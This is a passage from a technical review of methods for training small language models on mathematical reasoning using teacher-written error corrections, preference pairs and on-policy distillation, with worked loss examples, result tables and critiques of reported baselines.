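These gains are much larger than LeMa's, and they don't require GPT-4o as the teacher. When an open model, LLaMA-3.1-Nemotron-70B, wrote the corrections, the LLaMA3-8B student averaged 61.3%, still three points above the student trained on GPT-4o's fresh solutions.

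Pan and colleagues also re-ran LeMa with LLaMA3-8B and GPT-4o. It scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 32.8% on MATH, 3.0 and 1.0 points higher than training on fresh solutions. This supports LeMa with results from another team, though they don't say how many corrections they used.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of LEMMA's lead. DART-Math contains ordinary solutions without corrections, and includes more solutions for harder problems. Fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on a version with about 90,000 examples brought it to 81.7% on GSM8K and 42.6% on MATH, better than standard LEMMA on both. When Pan and colleagues also shifted their corrections towards harder problems, the model scored 83.1% and 44.8%. With both sets favoring hard problems, the advantage of corrections shrinks to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. This comparison is rough because a different teacher wrote DART-Math's solutions.

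An advantage of one or two points is consistent with the other controlled comparisons. LeMa's advantage on GSM8K was about 1.5 points with equal amounts of text, and Zhu and colleagues found a difference of less than a point between fresh solutions and randomly chosen correct corrections. Researchers may see smaller gains than those in LEMMA's main results, especially if their existing training data already favors hard problems.

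The location of the error matters far more in LEMMA than in LeMa. When Pan and colleagues left the wrong solutions at full length, their student scored nine points lower on MATH than the student with fresh solutions, probably because the wrong steps are now part of the target. Pan and colleagues don't mention excluding these steps from the loss, so a full-length wrong solution trains the student to write a series of mistakes before it reconsiders. In Ye and colleagues' data, each mistake is only a few words long, which may be why the mistakes did so little harm.

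A researcher using LeMa's format can tolerate some imprecision about where an error starts, as long as the explanation and the new steps are right. With a format like LEMMA's, the teacher's error locations need closer checking, because marking an error too late puts extra wrong steps into the training target.

Pan and colleagues print several of the trained student's answers as examples of reflection, and some are less impressive than the scores. In one, the student correctly works out the cost of three kinds of pastry, writes that it "made a mistake in the previous step" although it hadn't, and adds up the same correct amounts. In another, it calculates the area of a triangle as 25√2, turns this into 50, and then gives 25, which happens to be the right answer. Other examples show real repairs. In a problem about two people's ages, the student gets an age of 116.8, notices that it should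 be a whole number, and sets up the ratio correctly. The student has learned to reconsider, but it also writes as if it were correcting an error when there is none.

The LEMMA student scored 84.7% on a test that presents a wrong solution and asks for a correction. The student trained on fresh GPT-4o solutions and no corrections scored 80.0%, so most of the ability to correct errors seems to come from being better at mathematics.

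### When fine-tuning on corrections lowers scores

LeMa's students were fairly weak models in 2023, and almost any good training data would have improved them. Recent small models have already been trained extensively, so fine-tuning can do them more harm. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested two kinds of fine-tuning on mistakes as baselines for its own reinforcement-learning method. The students were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and the teacher had 27 billion.

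The first comparison, *Correction-SFT*, combines LeMa's corrected solutions with NAT, which adds a tag to the input marking the solution that follows as right or wrong. At test time, the student always gets the "correct" tag. In the second, *Error-reflection-SFT*, the teacher refines its own solution in light of the student's errors, and the student trains on the result.

In both cases, the student attempts each problem eight times during training. The teacher then helps with up to 96 of the hardest problems in each round, chosen from those on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. These are the 2B student's average scores on ten text tests, 16 image tests and five video tests:

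| Training | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developers' own | 45.3 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Imitation of correct teacher answers | 43.1 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| Correction-SFT | 44.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Error-reflection-SFT | 44.6 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |

Fine-tuning on corrections slightly improved the student's image scores but lowered its text and video scores. With Correction-SFT, the 0.8B student's text average also fell, from 25.2 to 23.8, while its image average rose from 41.0 to 41.9. The losses are small, and a single question on either of the two AIME contests in the text set changes the text average by a third of a point. But text and video scores fell for both students with both kinds of fine-tuning, so the losses are probably not due to chance.

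Reinforcement learning beat both kinds of fine-tuning on all three averages. In the version shown here, training makes the student's own successful attempts more probable, without giving it any teacher text to imitate. Every method drew the same number of new problems, but reinforcement learning could use attempts at up to 480 problems per round, while the teacher provided corrections for at most 96. Some of its lead may come from this additional training data.

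Imitating the teacher's correct answers lowered the text and video scores even more than training on corrections did, so the corrections themselves don't seem to be the main problem. Raising the learning rate when training on correct answers lowered the scores further. Lee and colleagues argue that small students memorize a much stronger teacher's answers and lose general abilities as a result. Training on corrections scored a point higher on text than training on correct teacher answers, about the same margin as in LeMa's controlled comparison. The two kinds of training also differ in other ways, so this may be a coincidence.

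Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to LeMa. First, all the training problems included images, so the text tests measure what happens to abilities that the training did not cover, whereas LeMa's students were tested on problems similar to those they trained on. Second, the NAT method also trains on wrong solutions, so Correction-SFT's targets probably include some, whereas LeMa keeps them out of the loss. A tag in the input may not be enough for a student to separate right and wrong solutions perfectly.

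A fairer test of LeMa on a modern student would use text problems and LeMa's original format, with the corrections mixed with ordinary solutions. It would compare the fine-tuned student with the same student before fine-tuning, both on the subject of the training data and on other subjects. Without that comparison, training on corrections could look better than training on fresh solutions even if both made the student worse.

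## Building preference pairs from correction traces

Fine-tuning on a correction makes the teacher's text more likely but doesn't directly make the student's mistake less likely. Preference training uses both texts, with the better one labeled *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*. A correction trace is already almost a preference pair, since it contains the student's faulty step and the teacher's replacement.

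Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-DPO* that training needs the rejected text too. They cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning that makes good outputs more likely also makes bad ones more likely. The marble student's "160 + 20 = 180" and the correct "80 + 160 + 20 = 260" share most of their symbols, so training on the correct line could easily make the wrong one more likely.

### The DPO loss

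Most of these methods use the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) or a close variant of it. For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

- x is the input, such as a problem and the first steps of a solution.
- y⁺ is the chosen text and y⁻ is the rejected text.
- π is the probability that the student currently gives a text, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the student, saved before preference training.
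- β is a positive number, set by the researcher, that controls how far the student moves from the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Each fraction compares the student now with the student at the start. Its logarithm, the *log-ratio*, is positive if the text has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The *margin* is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Here are three cases with β = 0.1:

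| Case | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen text more likely | +5 | −3 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Both texts less likely | −2 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

In the second case, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8. The chosen text is now about 148 times as likely as before (e⁵), and the rejected text is about a twentieth as likely. In the third case, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 10), which is also 0.8, so the loss is identical, but the chosen text is now about a seventh as likely as before. The student has become less likely to write either the error or the correction, and the lost probability has gone to other texts that nobody has checked.

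This happens in practice. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes theoretical work showing that DPO lowers the rejected text's probability faster than it raises the chosen text's. According to the survey, this is why DPO depends so much on the quality of the fine-tuning before it. Researchers should therefore record both log-ratios during training, because they can't distinguish the last two rows of the table using the loss alone. If the chosen log-ratio keeps falling, some fine-tuning on the chosen texts should raise it.

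### What goes into the pair

Correction data can produce several kinds of pair. For the marble problem, they might look like this:

| Method | Input | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Problem, steps 1 and 2 | "80 + 160 + 20 = 260" | "160 + 20 = 180" |
| SuperCorrect | Problem, steps 1 and 2 | Teacher's correction: "The sum omits the first jar. The total is 260." | Student's correction: "The third jar should hold 40. The total is 200." |
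| SFS-DPO | Problem, steps 1 to 3 | "Wait, something seems off. 80 + 160 + 20 = 260" | "The answer is 180." |
| SFS-DPO-R | Problem, steps 1 to 3 | "There is a mistake. The sum omits the first jar. 80 + 160 + 20 = 260" | "The answer is 180." |

Step-DPO trains the student to avoid the error, SuperCorrect trains it to write better corrections, and the two SFS-DPO methods train it to stop and repair an error it has just made.

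### A right step against a wrong step

The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If the chosen text is a correction that copies the valid prefix of the rejected text word for word, the prefix's terms cancel and don't affect the comparison. If the chosen text is a fresh solution, nothing cancels, so training also makes the student's correct early steps less likely.

Lai and colleagues blame this for the small gains that DPO usually brings in mathematics. Models that they trained on pairs of whole solutions were poor at telling chosen from rejected texts, and the margin soon stopped growing. Step-DPO compares single steps instead. Its pairs come from three stages:

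1. The student solves problems with known answers, numbering its steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order until the first error, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The student writes several continuations from the valid prefix. A correct next step from one of them becomes the chosen step.

About 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 updates raised accuracy on MATH by almost three points for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

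Unusually, the student writes its own repair in the third stage, although GPT-4 could have done so. Lai and colleagues found that self-written steps worked better than steps written by people or by GPT-4, which they attribute to the outside steps being unlike what the student would write. When GPT-4 writes the chosen step and the student writes the rejected one, the two differ in wording as well as correctness, so the student can widen the margin just by imitating GPT-4's wording. When the student writes both, correctness is the main consistent difference. In Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning results, the best corrections were likewise the ones the student was most likely to have written.

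This suggests using the teacher to locate the error and, where possible, the student to write the corrected step. The teacher's correction is still useful for steps the student never gets right, for which Step-DPO produces no pair.

Evidence is mixed on whether pairs of single steps work better than pairs of whole solutions. With Xu and colleagues' planted errors, step pairs did no better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a clearer advantage for steps. Their student generates six candidates for the next step, judges them two at a time, pairs the best with the worst, and continues from the best. If all the candidates tie, it goes back a step.

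Three rounds of judging individual steps raised a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH, while three rounds of judging whole solutions raised a similar starting model from 69.0% to 70.2%. With a 72B student, the step-level gain was only one point. The method needs no teacher corrections during these rounds, but the student first learned to judge steps from about 4,200 examples generated by OpenAI's o1.

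These pairs also cover every step, whereas Step-DPO uses only the first wrong step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) addresses the same limitation by training a separate model to score each step and weighting the training by those scores.

### The teacher's correction against the student's

In SuperCorrect, both texts in each preference pair are corrections. Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the student on 100,000 solutions that a teacher has put into a template with numbered steps, extra explanation of the difficult ones, and a summary of the general method. They then train it on 10,000 preference pairs, in which the teacher's correction of the first error is the chosen text and the student's is the rejected one.

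The accuracy of ordinary solutions on MATH rose at every stage:

| Student | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Template fine-tuning | Template, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.1% | 57.4% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 46.8% | 49.2% | 50.9% | 54.6% |

Preference training added 7.8 points for Qwen, 2.8 for Llama and 3.7 for DeepSeek. On GSM8K, it added between 2.3 and 2.5 points for all three. The 2.8 and 3.7 figures are slightly uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists scores after template fine-tuning of 54.1% for Llama and 51.6% for DeepSeek, which would make the gains 4.1 and 3.0 points.

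It is harder to tell what produced the gains. The two corrections in a pair differ in at least three ways: the teacher's is more often right, was written with access to the reference solution, and has the style of a much larger model. Any of these differences can widen the margin. For example, a student could learn to state results confidently without deriving them, as a writer who has seen the answer might.

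Style alone is unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek's gain, because MATH scores depend on the final answer and the gain is about 185 more problems solved. But a longer or more careful style could itself help. One useful control would be to give the student the reference solution too when it writes its correction. Another would be to pair the student's own right and wrong corrections, as Step-DPO does with steps.

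The method also rejects the student's correction even when it is right. Yang and colleagues found that roughly one in ten of the student's corrections was right before preference training. From those pairs, the student learns only to prefer the teacher's wording, and they would be easy to remove.

It's also unclear whether the rejected texts were necessary. Yang and colleagues don't report results for a student that was simply fine-tuned on the teacher's corrections after the template stage. They compare SuperCorrect with Reflexion, in which a model reviews its own attempts without further training, and beat it by 7.1 points with Qwen. This shows that training on 10,000 teacher corrections is better than training on none. They compare SuperCorrect with Step-DPO on only one problem, which is too few to show which method is better. The problem is to count how many of ten numbers are factors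 of 34 or multiples of 7. The Step-DPO student overlooks 56 and answers 5, while the SuperCorrect student correctly answers 6.

### The missing faulty step

The loss printed in *SuperCorrect* conditions the student on the problem and the steps before the error, but not on the faulty step. Taken literally, this loss would train the student in the marble example to write "The sum omits the first jar" after seeing only the problem and steps 1 and 2, which don't contain the sum.

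This may be only a slip in the notation. The teacher's correction format puts the cause and the repair inside the tag for the faulty step, so the output may begin by repeating that step. If the chosen and rejected texts both repeat it word for word, its tokens cancel in the loss, but the student still has it in context when writing the correction, just as it would if the step were in the input.

However, implementing the formula exactly as printed would train the student to announce errors it hasn't made. At best, the student might learn to mention a likely mistake in advance and avoid it, which could raise its first-pass accuracy. At worst, it would learn to write diagnoses unrelated to the text in front of it. Anyone reusing the method should put the faulty step in the input and check a few formatted examples by eye.

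### Checking the 55.1% baseline

SuperCorrect's largest gain depends on the starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model its developers had already fine-tuned. Yang and colleagues list it at 55.1% on MATH and 83.2% on GSM8K, but the developers' own *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 83.6% and 95.2%. The MATH baseline is 28.5 points below the developers' figure, and SuperCorrect's final score of 70.2% is 13.4 points below what the developers reported for the model before SuperCorrect training.

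A separate test supports the developers' figure. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the same instruct model with their own prompts and got 78.8% on 500 MATH problems and 91.5% on GSM8K.

One possible explanation is that Yang and colleagues started from the base model, before the developers' fine-tuning. The Qwen report lists the base model at 55.4% on MATH, close to 55.1%. The 15-point gain over the whole process could then be real, but the developers' own training raised the same base model to 83.6%. The GSM8K score doesn't fit this explanation well, since the report lists the base model at 91.6%, not 83.2%.

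Another possibility is that the evaluation failed to extract many of the instruct model's answers, perhaps because they were in an unexpected format. Part of the gain would then come from learning to format answers so that the program can extract them. A general fault in the evaluation is less likely, because some other models' scores are close to those in the Qwen report. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, for example, gets 49.6% on MATH in one paper and 52.9% in the other.

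Contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim, SuperCorrect did not produce the best 7B model for mathematics. Even Qwen's 1.5B instruct model scores 75.8% on MATH in its developers' tests. The 7.8-point gain from preference training is a fairer comparison, since the models with and without it had the same template fine-tuning and evaluation. But if training began with the instruct model, the template stage may have damaged it, and preference training may have restored some of what it lost. The gains of about three or four points for Llama and DeepSeek are a better guide to what this kind of training can add.

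### Detecting an error and then fixing it

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduces Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO), a second stage after Step-DPO that starts from the same 10,000 pairs. SFS-DPO moves the rejected step from each pair into the input, as if the student had just written it. The new chosen text is a phrase that signals doubt, followed by the correct step. The new rejected text is the student's next step when it continues from the error without correcting it. This gives 8,416 pairs without further use of a teacher.

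A second version, SFS-DPO-R, has GPT-4o explain the error and puts the explanation between the signal and the correct step. Because everything else stays the same, the comparison shows what the teacher's explanation adds. These are the average changes in accuracy across seven students, all relative to the students before any of this training:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO only | +0.90 | +0.31 |
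| Step-DPO, then SFS-DPO | +1.11 | +0.69 |
| Step-DPO, then SFS-DPO-R | +1.36 | +0.87 |

The explanation adds about a quarter of a point on MATH, or 12 of the 5,000 problems, and two or three of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K. It raised the score in 10 of the 14 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it in two. This is a very small gain in accuracy for thousands of teacher explanations. An and colleagues found that explanations mattered more in LeMa, but their student had to write a correction from scratch, whereas the SFS-DPO student already has the correct step as its target.

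Most of the gain on MATH comes from Step-DPO. Learning to detect and fix errors adds only 0.21 points without explanations and 0.46 with them. This second stage also trains the students for four more passes through its data, and the comparison does not include students that continued with Step-DPO for as long. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained the most on MATH, 3.4 points in total.

These are scores for a single answer, but not strictly for a first pass, because a student may repair an error before finishing the answer. The totals don't separate better steps from successful repairs.

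The second stage does not work alone. A version of Qwen2-7B that scored 53.9% on MATH fell to 53.1% when trained only on the pairs for detecting and fixing errors. Training with Step-DPO first and then on these pairs raised the score to 55.6%, while mixing the two in one stage gave 53.3%. The researchers argue that a student has to be fairly good at individual steps before it can judge and repair them. The pairs may add to the problem because each follows a wrong step, so this stage never rewards the student for continuing after a correct one.

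The researchers mark 9 of the 14 SFS-DPO-R results as significantly better than Step-DPO, but some of these marks are hard to accept. On GSM8K, one student model improves from 87.6% to 88.0%, a gain of five or six problems. With the test they used, a difference this small is significant only if no more than eight answers changed between right and wrong, which would be surprisingly few after another four passes of training.

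The most impressive results are on problem sets that the training did not cover, but they have the same weakness as SuperCorrect's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rises from 57.4% to 67.8% on the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam, and from 23.9% to 32.7% on undergraduate science problems. However, the Qwen report gives the untrained model 66.8% and 37.1% on what appear to be the same two sets, which would reduce the first gain to one point and turn the second into a loss of more than four. The averages in the table above don't have this problem, because their MATH and GSM8K baselines match Qwen's own scores exactly. But if the researchers copied those baselines instead of measuring them, a difference in evaluation could still account for gains of about a point.

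A more useful comparison involves LEMMA, Pan and colleagues' method of fine-tuning on solutions that contain a correction. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through its developers' own fine-tuning:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developers' own | 50.4% | 86.2% |
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 83.3% |
| SFS-DPO | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| SFS-DPO-R | 51.7% | 87.1% |

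LEMMA lowered both scores. Lee and colleagues also saw performance drop when they fine-tuned small modern students on corrections. Preference training avoided these drops, perhaps because the frozen copy in the DPO loss keeps the student close to its starting point, but its gains were small. For a student that is already well trained, the main advantage of preference pairs may be that they preserve its existing abilities.

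### Alternating preference training and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of training in a loop called R3. The training problems are pure arithmetic, with answers of up to four digits, and there are only about 700 of them. For each problem, the loop runs as follows:

1. The student writes its reasoning and answer inside specified tags. If the answer and the tags are both correct, the loop moves to the next problem.
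2. Otherwise, the teacher points out the errors and rewrites the solution. If the rewrite is still wrong, the teacher reviews and rewrites it again.
3. The correct rewrite and the student's attempt form a preference pair, and the student trains on it with DPO.
4. The student tries the problem again. If it fails, the loop repeats, up to a fixed limit.
5. The student also fine-tunes on the successful rewrites and on its own later correct answers.

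In one example, the student has to evaluate −(−(50 + 92) × 47 − 30) + 4 − 2. It drops the inner minus sign, miscalculates 142 × 47 as 6,654 and answers −6,622. A first rewrite restores the minus sign but keeps the wrong product and the wrong answer. A later rewrite corrects the product to 6,674, handles both minus signs and reaches the correct answer, 6,706.

The loss differs from ordinary DPO in two ways. It averages the log-ratio over the tokens in each text, so a long rewrite doesn't count for more just because it is long. It also uses the student from the previous round as the frozen copy, instead of the original student, so the student can move further from its starting point over many rounds.

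The best evidence for R3 comes from a control in which the teacher, Amazon Nova Premier, solved the same 700 problems itself and the student fine-tuned on those solutions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with MATH scores from a set of 500 problems:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's own solutions | 90.5% | 58.6% |
| Corrections, preference training only | 81.4% | 65.2% |
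| Corrections, fine-tuning only | 80.4% | 70.4% |
| Corrections, both | 90.1% | 71.6% |

The first row is a poor measure of the untrained model's mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues say the model often left out the required tags, so correct answers were marked wrong. When the Qwen developers gave the same model worked examples in the prompt, it scored 91.6% on GSM8K and 55.4% on MATH. Compared with those scores, R3 added nothing on GSM8K, though it may have added a good deal on MATH.

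The other rows are more informative. With both kinds of training, corrections beat the teacher's own solutions by 13 points on MATH, or 65 of the 500 problems, and were about level on GSM8K. Other controlled comparisons have found a much smaller advantage on MATH. But the R3 student also trained on its own correct answers and went through repeated rounds, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference.

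On MATH, fine-tuning on the corrections alone reached 70.4%, and adding DPO brought only 1.2 points more. On GSM8K, adding DPO brought almost ten points. Oddly, fine-tuning on corrections beat fine-tuning on the teacher's own solutions by 12 points on MATH, where the problems are harder, but lost by ten on GSM8K. Part of the reason could be that the students differed in how reliably they followed the answer format.

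The general model Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, gives a better idea of the overall gains. With the same teacher, its score rose from 83.1% to 88.3% on GSM8K but only from 62.4% to 63.6% on MATH. On MATH, preference training alone (66.2%) and fine-tuning alone (65.0%) each did better than the two combined. The model's scores on three small sets of competition problems fell slightly.

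The headline results also come from two different trained students. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 20% to 30%, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. With Nova Premier as the teacher, the score on a word puzzle rose from 40.7% to 53.3%. With the teachers swapped, the AIME score fell to 16.7% and the puzzle score did not change.

The teacher's explanations seem to matter more in R3 than in SFS-DPO. When the teacher rewrote solutions without first describing the errors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.6% on MATH, six points lower than with the full method and nearly five points lower than before training. The student doesn't train on the descriptions, so they probably help by making the rewrites better. This is a reason to ask the teacher for the cause of an error even when the training pair won't include that cause.

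Repeated rewriting also improved the chosen texts. Wang and colleagues read 164 examples and found that 23 of the first successful rewrites reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. After further rounds, the number fell to 8. A final-answer filter would have accepted all 23, and DPO would have trained the student to prefer the faulty reasoning.

Surprisingly, 700 sums improved the model's answers to word problems, but some of the improvement may have little to do with arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with 350 formal logic problems that involved no calculation, the GSM8K score still rose from 83.1% to 85.6%, about half the gain from arithmetic, while the MATH score stayed almost the same at 62.2%. R3 probably also teaches a general habit of working in orderly steps and presenting the answer as requested.

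## Correcting the student's own attempts while it trains

Stored corrections go out of date as the student changes. Suppose the student working on the marble problem begins by leaving out the first jar, and a researcher stores many corrections of that mistake. After some training, the student adds up all three jars but now takes a quarter of the wrong jar and answers 280. None of the stored corrections covers this error, and more training on them teaches the student to fix a mistake it no longer makes.

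In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that a student trained on fixed solutions can accumulate errors when it writes its own, because it must continue from partial solutions unlike those it trained on. They don't measure this effect, and researchers disagree about how much it matters. Lee and colleagues cite a later paper with Zhao as first author, whose subtitle includes the claim that "distilling on offline student rollouts is often better". Offline rollouts are attempts the student wrote earlier, so perhaps the attempts need to be the student's own but don't need to be newly written.

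### Next-word probabilities along the student's text

In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher supplies next-token probabilities along an attempt that the student has just written. Training moves the student's probabilities towards them by lowering a loss called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss at one position = Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) )

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss for an attempt is the average over its positions.

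Suppose the marble student has just written "160 + 20". It can still add the first jar if the next token is "+", but if the next token is "=", the total will be 180. Assume that only these two tokens are possible, and that the teacher gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and "=" a probability of 0.1.

| Student's probability of "+" | Student's probability of "=" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.794 |
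| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.226 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The loss in the first row is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.7) = 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.794. As the student's probability for "+" rises to 0.9, the loss falls to zero.

Methods that correct the student's attempts during training are usually compared with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The student attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, and the student learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

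Distillation gives a separate signal at each token, but the signal can become less useful after a mistake. If the student wrongly writes "= 180", the teacher has to predict the next tokens with that error in the context. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between teacher and student along whole attempts and found that it shrank towards the end in all five models. Training on the first 256 tokens also worked better than training on the last 256. Both results favor concentrating on the early part of an attempt, though the first error may come later.

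Training on the student's own attempts does not protect its other abilities. When Lee and colleagues distilled their teacher into the 2B student this way, the student's average score rose from 56.8 to 58.0 on image tests but fell from 45.3 to 43.8 on text tests and from 60.6 to 59.2 on video tests. Fine-tuning on corrections had produced a similar pattern.

### OPSD: a copy of the student that sees the solution

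Zhao, Xie and colleagues' method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), needs no larger model:

1. The student attempts a problem, writing at most 1,024 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original student receives the problem, a reference solution, and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. The student's attempt follows, as if the copy had written it.
3. Training moves the student, which has seen only the problem, towards the copy's next-token probabilities.

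OPSD is very cheap. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 50 updates, OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO took 114.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which have 30 problems each. After 100 updates, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for the 1.7B student, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the 4B, and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the 8B. The best checkpoints averaged 43.4%, 63.6% and 64.8%. Their claim that OPSD matches or beats GRPO at every size relies on these higher figures, because GRPO's best 4B average was 62.7%.

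Zhao, Xie and colleagues found that stylistic tokens can show much larger gaps than mathematical ones, so they cap how much any single token can add to the loss. Without the cap, training deteriorated. Shen and colleagues also cap each token's contribution, at 0.05, and note that the cap can make the loss negative and alters the updates.

In the marble example, "+" contributes 0.989, far above the cap, so its contribution becomes a constant 0.05 that training can't reduce. Training can then lower the loss only by making the mistaken "=" more likely. A real vocabulary has many more tokens, but the cap still removes the direct push towards any token that the teacher favors much more strongly than the student does. A researcher who wants to correct a specific step should check how often this happens at that step.

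### ROSD: training from the first error onward

A complete solution may be a poor guide to what went wrong in a particular attempt. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a close relative of OPSD in which the copy is given one of the student's successful attempts. On three sets of science questions, the copy and the student differed more on the valid reasoning before the first error than on the sentence containing it. Training therefore put more pressure on sound reasoning than on the mistake.

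Their alternative, reflective on-policy self-distillation (ROSD), works like this:

1. The student attempts each problem eight times. The method uses only problems with both right and wrong attempts.
2. The same model compares each wrong attempt with the shortest right one. It writes a short reflection on what failed and how to repair it, and quotes the sentence with the first error.
3. The teacher copy reads the reflection but not the right attempt, and supplies probabilities along the wrong attempt.
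4. The loss counts only from the quoted sentence onward. If a program can't find the quote in the attempt, the whole attempt counts.

For the marble problem, the reflection might be that the total must include the first jar, and the loss would start at step 3. The reflection gives the cause of the error and the quote gives its location, so together they are most of a correction trace. However, the student's own model writes both, and can do so only for problems the student sometimes solves.

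Zhao, Ma and colleagues trained and tested students separately on four sciences and on the use of software tools. These are the averages over the five subjects:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.9% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| SDPO | 67.0% | 72.5% | 50.3% |
| ROSD without the reflection | 67.6% | 70.5% | 51.0% |
| ROSD with loss on the whole attempt | 69.7% | 72.3% | 52.3% |
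| ROSD | 72.8% | 73.5% | 53.4% |

In the version without the reflection, the copy sees the full solution instead. This change lowered scores by 2.4 to 5.3 points, while training on the whole attempt lowered them by 1.1 to 3.1. Explaining the error therefore seems to help more than skipping the valid prefix. ROSD's lead over GRPO is only 0.7 points for Llama and 1.5 for the 8B student, so the 3-point lead for the 4B student may be unusually large.

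### RC-OPD: one hint for the error and another for the prefix

RC-OPD, a method from Shen and colleagues, splits the teacher's work between two models. An outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the correction trace. A frozen copy of the student then reads parts of the trace as hints and supplies the probabilities.

The copy gets a different hint for each part of the attempt. For the faulty step, the hint contains the cause of the error and the step's goal. In the marble example, this should make the copy give "+" a high probability after "160 + 20". For the valid prefix, the hint is the short derivation that leads to the repaired step.

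Each position in the valid prefix counts a tenth as much as a position in the faulty step, and the text after the faulty step doesn't count. The student trains on its original attempt. The method uses the repaired step mainly to test whether the student can reach the right answer from it. If two repairs fail this test, the method falls back on OPSD for that attempt.

| | OPSD | ROSD | RC-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
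| Model that finds the error | None | The student's own model | An outside model |
| Extra text for the teacher copy | Reference solution | Reflection on the attempt | Cause and goal for the faulty step, derivation for the prefix |
| Valid prefix | Counts fully | Doesn't count | Counts a tenth |
| Faulty step | Counts fully | Counts fully | Counts fully |
| Text after the faulty step | Counts fully | Counts fully | Doesn't count |

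Shen and colleagues tested the same three Qwen3 sizes on the same three contests, with four attempts per problem. Among the other methods, PW-OPSD performed best on average. It gives more weight to positions where the teacher copy is more reliable, without needing a diagnosis of the error.

| Student | Before training | OPSD | ROSD | PW-OPSD | RC-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.00% | 40.28% | 41.67% | 42.22% | 44.17% |
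| Qwen3-4B | 60.28% | 62.50% | 63.06% | 64.72% | 66.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.67% | 63.33% | 64.44% | 65.28% | 66.94% |

RC-OPD beat OPSD by 3.89, 3.61 and 3.61 points. Shen and colleagues report these gains as percentages of OPSD's scores (9.66%, 5.78% and 5.70%), which are easy to misread as points. Their OPSD scores are close to those Zhao, Xie and colleagues reported after 100 updates, so the baseline looks fair. A collaborator supplied the ROSD scores. PW-OPSD achieves at least half of RC-OPD's gain over OPSD at every size, without an outside model.

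The gains also vary by benchmark. For the 8B student, RC-OPD beat OPSD by 12.5 points on AIME 2025, tied with it on AIME 2024, and trailed it by 1.7 points on HMMT.

### How much of the gain could be luck

Each average covers 360 answers, from four attempts at each of 90 problems. RC-OPD produced 14 more right answers than OPSD for the 1.7B student and 13 more for each of the other two.

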